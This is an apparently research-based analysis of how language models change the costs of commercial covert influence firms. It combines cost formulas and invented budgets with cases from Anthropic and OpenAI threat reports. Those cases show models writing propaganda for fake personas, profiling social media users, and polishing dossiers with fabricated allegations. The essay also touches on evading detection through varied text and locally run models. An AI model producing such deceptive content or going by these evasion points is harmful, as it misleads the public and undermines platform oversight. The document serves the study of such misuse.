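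Language model prices have fallen partly because of competition. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80%, at a time when cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on American developers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year, and in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold annual fall. These estimates rely on benchmark tests, so they are only indirect evidence of how the price of a convincing comment in Polish has changed.

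The usable-output rate has probably risen too, though no influence firm has published one. Musser cites an experiment in which GPT-3, a model from 2020, wrote 18 propaganda articles and the researchers rejected only two as irrelevant. Relevance is a weak test of usability, but current models write far better than GPT-3. A *p* of 0.95 seems reasonable for short posts when the model agrees to write them, but *p* will be lower if it often refuses.

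The next table repeats the worked case with these newer values. It keeps α at 6 and the wage and output that gave the 44 cents.

| Assumptions | Cost per post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| People write every post | 44 cents | — |
| 2023 case: *IC* of one cent, *p* of 0.75 | 11.1 cents | 75% |
| Luna's 2026 price, *p* of 0.75 | 9.8 cents | 78% |
| Luna's 2026 price, *p* of 0.95 | 7.7 cents | 82% |
| The same, but a worker checks only one post in ten | 0.8 cents | 98% |

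The cost of running the model falls by about 99% between the second row and the third, but the cost of a post falls by only 1.3 cents, because nearly all of the remaining cost is the reviewer's wage. Even with a free model that never made a mistake, a firm would still pay one sixth of the original labor cost. It could use GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model that costs about 1.2 cents for the same prompt and post, and still save 80%.

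Averaging over Musser's full ranges instead of using a single α gives a similar result. At Luna's price, the break-even *p* falls from 0.25 to about 0.20. If *p* is 0.95, the firm saves about 79% of its writing costs, or $3.5 million over 10 million posts.

Cheaper models make more difference where labor is cheapest. Cyber Front Z's lowest labor cost was 6 cents a comment. With *p* at 0.75 and α at 6, a model that cost one cent per output would have saved 56% of that in 2023, or 3.3 cents a comment. At Luna's price the saving is 78%, though in money it rises only to 4.7 cents.

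To save much more, a firm has to stop having people read every post. Some operators seem to be trying this. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes several networks that experimented with automating both the production and distribution of AI content. Every covert network in the report used some generative AI, but that could mean anything from a profile photo to fully automated production, so we can't infer how many firms have stopped using reviewers.

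A second model could check the writing. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) tested whether small models that a firm can run itself could write consistently in the voice of a political persona, and used a model instead of people to judge the results. The personas stayed consistent. However, a model's approval is weaker evidence than a resident's, because the model may miss things that would make a resident suspicious.

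Supervision also explains why some estimates of the saving are so much larger than Musser's. *Tailored Truths* (2025) priced debates in which a model tries to change one person's mind. Each debate took about 15 minutes and cost less than half a cent in model fees. The paper estimated that the model was 28 to 147 times as cost-effective as a human, depending on which reports of pay in scam operations and state campaigns it used. Those figures assume that nobody supervises the conversation. If a worker had to approve every message at an α of 6, the model could be at most six times cheaper.

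### From writing to the whole budget

Musser points out that maintaining a large network of accounts often costs more than producing content for it. The calculation leaves out this expense because it covers a propaganda outfit that already has its accounts and is deciding whether to start using AI. A new campaign has to pay for the accounts as well as the content.

To include the other costs, divide the budget into tasks. Let *s*ᵢ be the cost share of task *i*, and *r*ᵢ the fraction by which AI cuts the cost of that task. The total saving is

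$$S = \sum_i s_i r_i$$

For example, if writing takes 20% of the budget and AI makes it 80% cheaper, the firm saves 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. *r* can be at most 1, when the task becomes free, so AI writing can save this firm at most 20%. In Recorded Future's purchase from Raskolnikov, the two articles accounted for 5% of the bill at his list prices, so free articles would have saved at most 5%.

The shares should come from the firm's costs, not the client's bill. The formula also assumes that the campaign stays the same size. If a firm uses cheap text to publish ten times as much, it may need more accounts, which would make *r* for accounts negative.

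Real budgets rarely separate the tasks this clearly. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes a Social Design Agency proposal for a fake research institute in Israel. The institute would have published dozens of papers, studies and videos a month to give the agency's stories a respectable source that journalists could quote. The proposal budgeted 8.8 million rubles (about $125,000) over the first six months for an office in Haifa, registration, equipment and salaries for three Israeli founders. It set aside about 3 million rubles a month for creating and promoting content.

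If the monthly sum came on top of the 8.8 million, the six-month total was 26.8 million rubles, and a third of it would have paid for things that a language model can't replace. The proposal, as Blau describes it, doesn't separate the cost of writing from the cost of promotion. If writing took half of the monthly sum, it made up 34% of the total, and AI that made writing 80% cheaper would have saved 27% of the total. If writing took a tenth, the saving would have been about 5%.

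### Three hypothetical budgets

The shares and savings in the next table are invented. The first firm is a comment farm that employs people to write comments under news stories. The second runs fake news sites in several languages, and the third plans and runs a candidate's whole election campaign.

| Task | Cost cut by AI (*r*) | Comment farm | Fake news sites | Election campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
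| Writing | 80% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Translation | 80% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| Software | 50% | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| Reporting to the client | 60% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Research and planning | 30% | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Accounts, phone numbers and hosting | 0% | 15% | 10% | 12% |
| Advertising, placement and influencers | 0% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Management and premises | 0% | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| **Total saving** | | **51%** | **44%** | **15%** |
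| Saving if only writing were free | | 50% | 25% | 5% |

The 80% figure for writing is close to the estimate for reviewed posts at current prices. Translation gets the same figure because someone who knows the language should still read the result. AI can write much of the software, but a programmer has to repair it when a platform changes its defenses. A model can turn a month of view counts into a report, but someone has to collect the counts first. Research gets the lowest figure above zero because some of the information has to come from people, as in the port campaign.

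Using a language model saves the comment farm about half of its budget (51%), with 40 of those percentage points coming from writing. The farm divides its budget much as the Internet Research Agency did, where writing could have taken up to half of the budget. With the same money, the farm could run about twice as many campaigns of the same size.

The fake news firm spends half as large a share of its budget on writing but saves almost as much overall, because translation and software contribute another 19.5 points. Model fees for writing at this scale are very low. The French agency in Anthropic's report published at least 8,913 articles. If each needed a 3,000-token prompt and ran to about 800 words, GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's mid-priced model, could write them all for about $150. At Doctor Zhivago's price of $15 each, they would have cost about $134,000. The difference should not be counted as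 a saving, because the agency is unlikely to have ordered so many articles at that price.

The saving on translation depends on how the firm translated before. Machine translation was available long before ChatGPT, and if the firm already used it without checking the results, a language model would give it better translations but save it almost nothing. The total saving would then be 32% instead of 44%.

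The election firm saves 15% of its costs, with writing contributing only 4 percentage points. If writing's share of costs doubled to 10%, and advertising and placement shrank to make room, the firm would save 19%. Even if all five tasks that AI can help with were free, it would save 28%. Cutting the cost of distribution by 20% would save the firm 9% of its total costs, more than twice what AI saves it on writing.

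Large campaigns spend heavily on access to an audience. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* reports that in May 2024 the Russian network known as the Company set aside nearly $100,000, partly to keep the radio station Lengo Sengo running in the Central African Republic. At Musser's average labor cost, the same money would have paid for more than 200,000 posts written by people.

Software could become a more important source of savings than the table suggests. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) describes "cyborg propaganda", in which a central system generates messages and real people with verified accounts approve and post them. The paper argues that AI coding makes the system cheaper to build, and that the system can then generate thousands of different messages for almost nothing. With volunteers, the organizer also wouldn't have to pay for fake accounts. But someone has to recruit the volunteers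 and keep them interested, a cost that a comment farm doesn't have.

A firm won't necessarily take every saving open to it. Musser suggests that private firms have more reason to cut costs than government offices, where a department's standing may depend on how many people it employs. Even so, propagandists may settle for whatever is easy and good enough. Russia made little use of deepfakes for years after the technology appeared, despite predictions that they would become widespread.

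### Copying as an alternative

The savings above are relative to paying a worker to write the text. But a firm can also copy text that somebody else has written, which costs almost nothing and needs no AI. If firms were already doing this, the estimates are too high.

One recent operation had access to a good language model and still copied most of its articles. The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" of nearly 200 countries, in which Russia ranks fourth. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the institute and very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's website linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about the China-Pakistan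 Economic Corridor, appeared to come from Cambridge University Press but carried another professor's name, and another, about migration, named a food scientist as its author.

Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in Brno, learned that he was on the institute's list of experts only when journalists contacted him, according to *International Burke Institute* (Šlerka, 2026). The institute resembles one that the Social Design Agency had proposed, and Šlerka discusses it alongside the agency's leaked plans. But Blau found no sign in the files that the agency had set up the institute it proposed.

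Copying suited this job because a fake institute needs to look scholarly, and a real scholar's article does that at least as well as anything a model would write. Where the operators had nothing to copy, they used ChatGPT to write posts advertising the institute's articles, replies to particular people on the newsletter platform Substack, and German posts for a Telegram channel. It also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarized their activity in Russian, which may have helped with reporting.

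Some other articles on the site seem to have been written by a speaker of a Slavic language and then machine translated. One calls Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", and Germans called the government the traffic-light coalition after the colors of its three parties. Correcting the article with ChatGPT would have cost a cent or two, and the operators were already asking ChatGPT to remove traces of Russian from their social media posts. They left the article uncorrected, which fits Musser's suggestion that propagandists often settle for text that is good enough.

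Jessica Brandt, a former US intelligence official, gives AI a larger role. She writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the campaign shows how AI helps operators produce targeted content at scale, though she concedes that the campaign's reach was modest. The Council's summary of the article credits ChatGPT with helping to build the institute, but OpenAI found that its models had not generated the articles or the country reports on the website. OpenAI's finding covers only its own models, so another company's model could have written some of the reports. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings.

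Suppose the fake news firm has a budget of $100,000, of which $25,000 goes to writers. If it instead pays someone $2,000 to find and paste articles, it spends $77,000 in total. A language model that cuts the cost of producing articles by 80% would save the firm $20,000 if it employed writers, but only $1,600 if it employed the copier. With the copier, the firm still saves $24,000 on its other tasks, so its total saving is $25,600, or 33% of the $77,000.

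Musser replies to the copying objection in two ways. The first is that the 44-cent figure already allows for copying, because pasted text counted toward the quotas. That is a fair answer for the average post, but a firm can still copy an old post for almost nothing.

Counting pasted posts also makes the assumed review speeds look optimistic. At Cyber Front Z's upper rate of 25 comments an hour, a worker would have to review 150 outputs an hour for an α of 6, or one every 24 seconds, and one about every 14 seconds for an α of 10. A worker might manage that with one-line comments but not with replies that have to fit a conversation.

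Musser's second reply is that copied posts are easy to link, because an investigator can search for a distinctive sentence and find the other accounts that used it. According to a summary for CSET, the Georgetown University research center that employed Musser, AI text may be harder to detect than repetitive human text because it is more varied. This would reduce the cost of accounts rather than the cost of writing. If varied posts let the comment farm's accounts last twice as long, the farm might spend half as much on accounts, which would add 7.5 percentage points to its 51% saving.

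Nobody has measured whether accounts last longer, and there are reasons to expect a smaller gain. Meta removes covert networks based on how the accounts behave, not on what they post, so rewording a post won't hide accounts that the same people visibly control. AI writing can also be recognizable. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* warns that its personas might be detectable because they are so consistent. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) compared articles from the Russian operation Storm-1516 with those of a French newspaper group and concluded that Llama 3 models had most likely written the Storm-1516 articles. Anyone can download Llama 3, so its use is weaker evidence that sites are linked than a copied sentence would be, but it can help investigators decide which sites to examine together.

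Using a company's model also lets the company see the text before anyone posts it. OpenAI found the institute and its copied articles by investigating AI-generated social media posts. Writing the posts by hand would have cost the operators a little more in wages but left no record with OpenAI.

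## What have paid influence firms used language models for?

The savings in the three hypothetical budgets depend on which tasks a firm gives to a model. The best evidence of what firms do comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which investigate and ban customers who use their models for covert campaigns, and publish some of the cases. Since 2024 the two companies have described at least ten actual or apparent sellers of influence. All ten used a model to write something, and several also used one to build software, run accounts, study targets or produce reports.

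### Choosing when to like, share or comment

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Each account had a persona with its own political leanings. The business used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore another user's post, depending on what the client wanted. It also used Claude to write the comments in the appropriate language, write prompts for image generators and evaluate the resulting images.

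Anthropic did not name the operator or the clients, all of whom were outside the United States. The operator kept a separate set of messages for each client. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that any state was paying.

Suppose workers made these choices by hand, reading 50 posts a day for each of 100 accounts and spending 20 seconds on each post. This would take about 28 hours of work a day and cost up to $77 at Cyber Front Z's wages. A model given 1,000 tokens of instructions for each choice would do it for about 50 cents at GPT-6 Luna's price. The numbers of posts and seconds are invented, but they suggest that a well-funded client could have bought this service before language models existed. A simple script that liked every post mentioning a politician was even cheaper, but it could not tell praise from sarcasm. Compared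 with a script, a model therefore makes better choices but saves no wages.

Anthropic reported that the network engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. That figure seems to count the accounts the network interacted with, not the people who answered or noticed. None of the content went viral, but the operator wasn't trying for that and instead had the personas promote moderate political views over a long period. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* cites this network in arguing that the Breakout Scale suits some operations poorly. A better measure might be how many strangers kept talking to a persona, which Anthropic did not report.

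### Comments and articles to order

The earliest of the ten cases is STOIC, a political campaign management firm in Israel. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Zero Zeno”* (2024), the firm used OpenAI's models to write web articles, social media comments and short biographies for fake people. It targeted audiences in Canada, the United States and Israel, then India, and seemed to be preparing to target Ghana. One account switched from Canadian to Indian politics within four days.

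STOIC ran its accounts carelessly. Its replies to prominent people usually had nothing to do with the original post. For example, a comment about Qatar "buying up" America appeared under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. Sometimes two accounts with the same profile picture replied to the same person. The accounts received little engagement, mostly from each other. In the network that Anthropic found a year later, Claude chose each reaction based on the post, which should at least prevent irrelevant replies.

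STOIC was one of five covert operations that OpenAI disrupted in three months. In *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), OpenAI judged that its models had not meaningfully increased the audience of any of the five.

Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, used a model for more of the work. According to OpenAI's *Operation "High Five"* (2025), the operators first had ChatGPT analyze posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. They then asked it for large numbers of comments on each theme, typically up to ten words long, praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticizing Vice President Sara Duterte. Finally, they had it write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for the current client and possible new ones.

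The operation posted at least thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. On TikTok, dozens of accounts commented on videos from five channels that the operation itself ran, so much of the apparent conversation came from the firm. Most of the comments OpenAI found drew no replies, likes or shares, and the rest drew single-digit numbers. Without a language model, 5,000 comments this short would have cost $300 to $700 at Cyber Front Z's labor costs. Comm&Sense had not answered a request for comment when the Inquirer published *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov't drive*.

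Anthropic found one person in Kenya, using the name "Elkins Marketer", who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices, and others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. The marketer used the same template, word for word, to promote retail brands. People had already chosen the topics, talking points and hashtags, and had often drafted the tweets, so Claude did only the last part of the writing, which was to make the tweets sound more natural. Anthropic found no sign that the campaign spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

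OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. An operator for hire in Pakistan worked on it with Russian speakers. The operator wrote prompts in English and the others mostly in Russian, and ChatGPT produced the articles and comments in Argentinian Spanish. The team also used ChatGPT to translate one set of instructions from Russian into English, apparently for a colleague of the operator in Pakistan. Another set of instructions required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress reports.

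Some of these accounts commented on Rolling Stone Argentina's posts about music to complain about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev, and one reader answered "eh????". The operation's Facebook posts typically drew single-digit engagement, but regional news outlets in Argentina seem to have published some of the articles. OpenAI could not find out how the operation submitted them or why the outlets accepted them.

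LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind the 70 fake news sites, automated much more. Claude wrote some articles and rewrote others from real journalism, often adding a political angle. The agency sometimes had it rewrite one story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Every prompt specified a fixed format and length so that software could publish the text automatically. Seventy matching X accounts and more than 250 commenting accounts then promoted the articles, but Anthropic did not report that Claude ran those accounts.

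Anthropic could not establish who was paying LKM, but it found signs that one or more customers had a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. In September 2025, for example, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict within three minutes. Only 318 of the 8,913 articles, less than 4%, were about Congo. The others may have served other clients, since the agency also targeted the United States, Brazil and France. Some may have been there only to make the sites look like busy newsrooms and rank higher in searches. A firm can also get such filler by copying, as the International Burke Institute did.

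The Russian network Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, used ChatGPT to write posts and to find customers. One user had it translate a list of services for unnamed clients, which included running accounts and placing paid articles in French-language media. The same user asked it to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so the budget figure is at most evidence of an asking price.

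OpenAI also traced what happened to seven tweets that a Rybar user generated with a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each from a different account. One from an account with more than 600,000 followers received more than 150,000 views, while another from an account with 827 followers received 57. The follower counts explain this difference much better than anything in the text of the tweets.

### Software, voter data and office work

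BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian election platform, sold access to a system for running and tracking about 1,000 fake X accounts. It built the system's dashboards with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users could set how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone requested a million on the prime minister's account. Engagement sellers already offered artificial views, but BBS included them in the same package as the accounts and the content.

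The platform also had a targeting system, built with Claude, that combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records. It covered all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies and focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive subjects. Claude also rewrote stories from real Malaysian outlets for a fake news site called Malaysia Pulse, which republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without attribution.

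People made up the allegations in the platform's dossiers on an opposition politician and civil society groups, and Claude then helped write and revise the documents. Claude's research found nothing to support the claims about named individuals. The company's documentation called the product a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". Anthropic found no evidence that the product had reached real communities, or that the company had won the contract it sought with Malaysia's communications regulator.

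A second vendor used Claude mainly for surveillance. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account run by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence company. The user was building a platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf region. Claude read posts in batches of about 25 and recorded each author's likely location, demographic group and political leanings, with a confidence rating. It also wrote posts in four languages for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics. The user was preparing more than 255 fake accounts, but Anthropic stopped the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had used it against real targets.

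OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the most ordinary use of AI. The users were probably on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They wrote prompts in Chinese and received comments in English, in which supposed Americans complained that data centers were raising their electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

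Besides comments, the same users had ChatGPT write code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used it to extract usernames from text, format data for worksheets and polish work reports. One of these reports described a plan to combine ordinary Facebook posts with advertisements and to keep testing which topics and formats did best.

The table lists the ten sellers. The companies say little about what people did, so the column on human work is partly inferred from what they do not attribute to a model. The categories come from the Breakout Scale.

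| Seller and year of report | Done by AI | Apparently left to people | Scale | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOIC, Israel (2024) | Articles, comments, biographies | Running and replacing accounts | Four websites and accounts on several platforms | Category Two |
| Unnamed multi-client business (2025) | Choosing reactions, writing comments, maintaining personas | Clients' messages | More than 100 accounts | Nothing viral |
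| Comm&Sense, Philippines (2025) | Themes, comments, pitches, statistics | Running channels, posting | Thousands of comments | Category Two |
| Operator for hire, Pakistan, with Russian speakers (2026) | Translation, articles, comments | Instructions, posting, placing articles | Six Facebook pages | Low Category Four |
| Rybar, Russia (2026) | Posts, translation, sales proposals | Building a following | Many X and Telegram accounts | High Category Three |
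| Chinese contractor (2026) | Comments, images, code, work reports | Strategy, posting | Not reported | No meaningful spread |
| LKM Company, France (2026) | Writing and rewriting articles | Finding customers, running accounts | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles, 320 accounts | Category Two |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey (2026) | Software, targeting, rewriting news, dossiers | Inventing allegations, seeking contracts | About 1,000 accounts | Category Two |
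| Kenyan marketer (2026) | Polishing batches of 50 tweets | Topics, drafts, posting | One platform | Category One |
| S2T (2026) | Software, sorting posts, posts for personas | Choosing whom to monitor | More than 255 accounts in preparation | None found |

### GoLaxy's claims

GoLaxy claimed in leaked files to offer much more than any of these sellers is known to have delivered. Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, received a link to the files in April 2025 and studied them with the political scientist Brett Benson. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe a system that collects millions of pieces of social media data, builds psychological profiles and uses the Chinese model DeepSeek to operate fake personas. Each persona could supposedly adapt to a single target. The files included dossiers on 2,000 American public figures, among them at least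 117 Republican members of Congress.

Accounts of the leak differ on whether the system was in use. Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy "is already undertaking such operations". Researchers told Defense One (2025) that the company had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. The web page for Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* describes a firm that "deploys AI-driven propaganda at scale". The New York Times was more careful in a news report excerpted in the AI Incident Database, writing that GoLaxy "privately claims" it can reshape public opinion for the Chinese government, and GoLaxy denied everything to the newspaper.

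The available sources describe the system in much more detail than they document its use. Ohlberg reports that researchers examined the fake accounts named in the files and found them at an early stage, with no sign yet of sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy was experimenting with software that produces and spreads comments, reposts and likes without human involvement, but fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly in testing. The dossiers show that the company collected information about Americans, but not that a persona ever communicated with any, and The Record gives no examples of personas' posts or responses to them.

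The leak is still good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build. The company was selling software for monitoring public opinion by 2009, and according to the documents it has nearly 1,000 employees and ties to military and civilian intelligence. But an internal document can be unreliable even if nobody meant to publish it, as the Social Design Agency's reports to its client showed. Goldstein and Benson's conclusion may have become more accurate since they reached it. The files are at least 20 months old, models have improved greatly, and BBS Bilisim has since used a rented American model to build a smaller system with many of the same parts.

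The Chinese operations that OpenAI has documented rely heavily on people. In a case from OpenAI's February 2026 report, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement mentioned 300 operators in one province alone. These operators worked for the state, not a firm, but the province still employed them even though they had access to AI models.

### Labor replaced and work added

A firm could have paid people to do most of the writing in these cases. Fifty tweets would have cost between $3 and $95 at the Russian troll factories' labor costs, and the Kenyan marketer had already done part of the work by writing drafts. Comm&Sense could also have paid people to write its ten-word comments. Using a model is faster and saves some wages, but the client receives much the same product.

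Translation is different, because it lets a seller offer languages that nobody on the staff can write. The operator in Pakistan probably could not have supplied comments in Argentinian Spanish without ChatGPT, and the Chinese contractor's staff relied on it for English. LKM would otherwise have needed writers or translators for about 20 languages. This work was new for the sellers but less new for their clients, who could have hired somebody in Argentina or the United States, perhaps at a higher price.

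When these firms used models to build software, the models mostly did work that programmers would otherwise have done. Team Jorge had already offered a system for managing thousands of fake accounts, so BBS Bilisim was selling something others could already make. The Chinese contractor's case may be closer to new work. Members of a social media team were asking for small pieces of code, and if they couldn't program, they would otherwise have copied usernames by hand or waited for a colleague who could write the code. Saving a commenter 20 minutes a day wouldn't justify hiring an engineer, but it is enough reason to ask a model for the code.

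In account management, most clearly at the multi-client business, AI replaced a worker's judgment about when to react and what to say. A single operator may also have gained more than the saving on wages, because three or four employees would have to learn each client's position, stay in character and keep quiet about the job. But none of the cases shows a model obtaining phone numbers or persuading real people to follow an account. Even with good biographies, STOIC had the expense of replacing accounts whenever a platform disabled them.

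AI most plausibly made new work possible in targeting. A model could do much of the reading that the Social Design Agency's monitoring team did to keep up with opinion leaders. S2T's platform was meant to classify ordinary users as well, and no team of that size could read what a whole population writes. BBS Bilisim's constituency profiles were less new, because political consultants were already combining census and voter data. There is no evidence that better targeting by S2T or BBS Bilisim changed what anybody believed or did. S2T's system never left the pilot stage, and BBS Bilisim's content did not spread beyond its own accounts.

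Client reporting is routine office work, and the models did it faster. Comm&Sense needed statistics and pitches, the Chinese contractor needed work reports, and BBS Bilisim needed a dashboard. Such reporting can make a weak campaign easier to sell. Comm&Sense could cite thousands of comments and five TikTok channels in a pitch even though almost no one had responded to them.

### How the evidence is biased

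Anthropic and OpenAI can investigate only what people do with their own models. OpenAI discovered the International Burke Institute through social media posts, which were a small part of that operation. A Russian-linked user who wrote about African politics with ChatGPT also used Google's Gemini for images. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no record with either company, so we can't tell from the ten cases how many firms use AI or which models they prefer.

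One state operation shows how easily an AI company can miss a whole campaign. In October 2025 the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and it refused. Later that month the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also described running the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen locally. If the user had polished the report with one of those models instead, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

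The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that the examples in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Three of its nine influence cases involve commercial sellers, but nothing reliable about the market can be inferred from that proportion. Elaborate systems like BBS Bilisim's are probably overrepresented. An agency that uses a model once a week to fix the grammar in its fake reviews would probably be left out, even if such agencies are common.

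Investigators may also recognize a commercial seller more easily when it uses AI for business paperwork. Comm&Sense's requests for sales pitches and ordinary marketing copy helped reveal that it was a firm with several clients. The Chinese contractor uploaded reports about its aims and methods. A firm that asked only for political comments could be mistaken for an enthusiastic supporter, so using AI for client reports may be less common among influence firms in general than among those that have been caught.

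An AI company can't see what happens to a campaign's text once the user copies it somewhere else, so Anthropic relies on open-source research, public reporting and data shared by other companies to judge reach. Bans also cut campaigns short, as when OpenAI stopped STOIC's comments about the Indian election within 24 hours. OpenAI warns that its engagement figures for STOIC may be incomplete because social media platforms may have deleted accounts before anyone counted their views. The observed reach is therefore lower than it would have been if nobody had intervened.

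Early intervention does not explain every failure, though, because LKM's and Comm&Sense's campaigns had time to attract at least some attention. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM's operation early, but the agency registered its sites in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers accounts it disrupted from December 2025 onward. LKM had therefore been running its network for several months and had published thousands of articles, most of which seem to have found few readers. Comm&Sense's TikTok channels began posting in mid-February 2025, up to three and a half months before OpenAI published the case.

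Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in how the cases are seen, because threat reports make them look vigilant and low reach suggests that their products did little harm. Both companies choose the Breakout categories for their own cases. But they publish account names, websites or screenshots that outsiders can check, and independent researchers had written about STOIC's network before OpenAI did.

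The companies know what a user asked for, but they usually don't know how many people the firm employed, what it paid them or what it charged, which are the figures that matter most for estimating savings. None of the ten cases includes the firm's payroll from both before and after it began using a model.

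## Who benefits from the savings: firms, existing clients or new buyers?

A firm that cuts its costs with a language model does not have to lower its prices. Suppose a client pays $100,000 for a campaign that costs the firm $80,000 to produce. AI then cuts the production cost by 20%, to $64,000, a larger saving than the hypothetical election firm's but a smaller one than the fake news firm's. How much of the $16,000 saving the firm keeps depends mostly on how easily the client can hire someone else.

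### Where the $16,000 can go

| What happens | Client pays | Firm spends | Firm's profit | Client receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | Original campaign |
| Firm keeps the saving | $100,000 | $64,000 | $36,000 | Original campaign |
| Firm without rivals cuts its price to win more clients | $92,000 | $64,000 | $28,000 | Original campaign |
| Rivals compete on price | $84,000 | $64,000 | $20,000 | Original campaign |
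| Firm produces more for the same fee | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 25% more |

The firm can keep the whole saving if the client doesn't know that costs have fallen or can't switch to another firm. Buyers of covert campaigns can't easily compare offers, because every firm they ask for a quote learns what they are planning. Recorded Future hired two sellers, for example, and Doctor Zhivago asked more than twice as much as Raskolnikov for the same placements. That gap suggests weak price competition, though we don't know how often the more expensive seller found buyers.

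Even a firm without rivals may cut its price somewhat. If the number of clients falls in a straight line as the price rises, the most profitable price is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_0 + c)$$

where *c* is the cost of a campaign and *P*₀ is the price at which nobody would buy. With *P*₀ at $120,000, the best price falls from $100,000 to $92,000, and the firm gains 40% more clients. It passes on half of the saving, but that fraction would change if demand did not follow a straight line.

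Competition can push the price down to $84,000 if several firms have the same tools and the client can compare the firms. This seems most likely in the Chinese public-opinion industry that Ohlberg describes, where many sellers compete for contracts that agencies announce publicly.

A firm can also keep its price and profit the same and deliver more. This suits clients with a fixed budget to spend, but the campaign grows by 25% only if the firm expands everything in it, including accounts and advertising. If the firm spends the whole $16,000 on posts, at the 7.7 cents each estimated earlier, it gets more than 200,000 posts but no new accounts to publish them. *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), found that AI had made campaign production faster and larger. That fits this outcome, but it isn't evidence of what hired firms charged.

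New firms can enter the market if AI lowers the cost of getting started. If a newcomer used to spend $200,000 on writers, translators and software before its first contract, it needed ten contracts at a profit of $20,000 each to recover the money. If AI cuts the starting cost to $40,000 and the price stays at $100,000, two contracts at the same profit are enough. Each entrant then makes it harder for existing firms to keep the price at $100,000.

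Ordinary marketing agencies may find it easiest to start selling covert influence because they already have clients, staff and a plausible reason to run many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes users who promoted a news brand called Newstop Africa and also made advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed online gambling. OpenAI thought this mix was consistent with a company selling covert influence alongside normal advertising.

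### What the three buyers can do now

Language models have given the state, the political campaign and the person with a few hundred dollars more options. The next table repeats the invented monthly post counts from the earlier comparison and adds what each buyer could do alone, using a model.

| Buyer | Best option before AI | Alone with a model | Firm keeps the saving | Firm produces more | Uplift |
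|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with a large budget | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Mid-sized political campaign | 3,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,600 | 0 to 600 |
| Person with a few hundred dollars | 100 | 1,200 | cannot afford one | cannot afford one | 1,100 |

The campaign gains 600 posts if the firm uses its saving to produce more, but nothing if the firm keeps the money. The campaign could threaten to do the work itself, but the threat is weak when its volunteers can produce only half as much as the firm. Better tools for volunteers would strengthen that threat, so the firm would have to make a better offer even if the campaign never used them.

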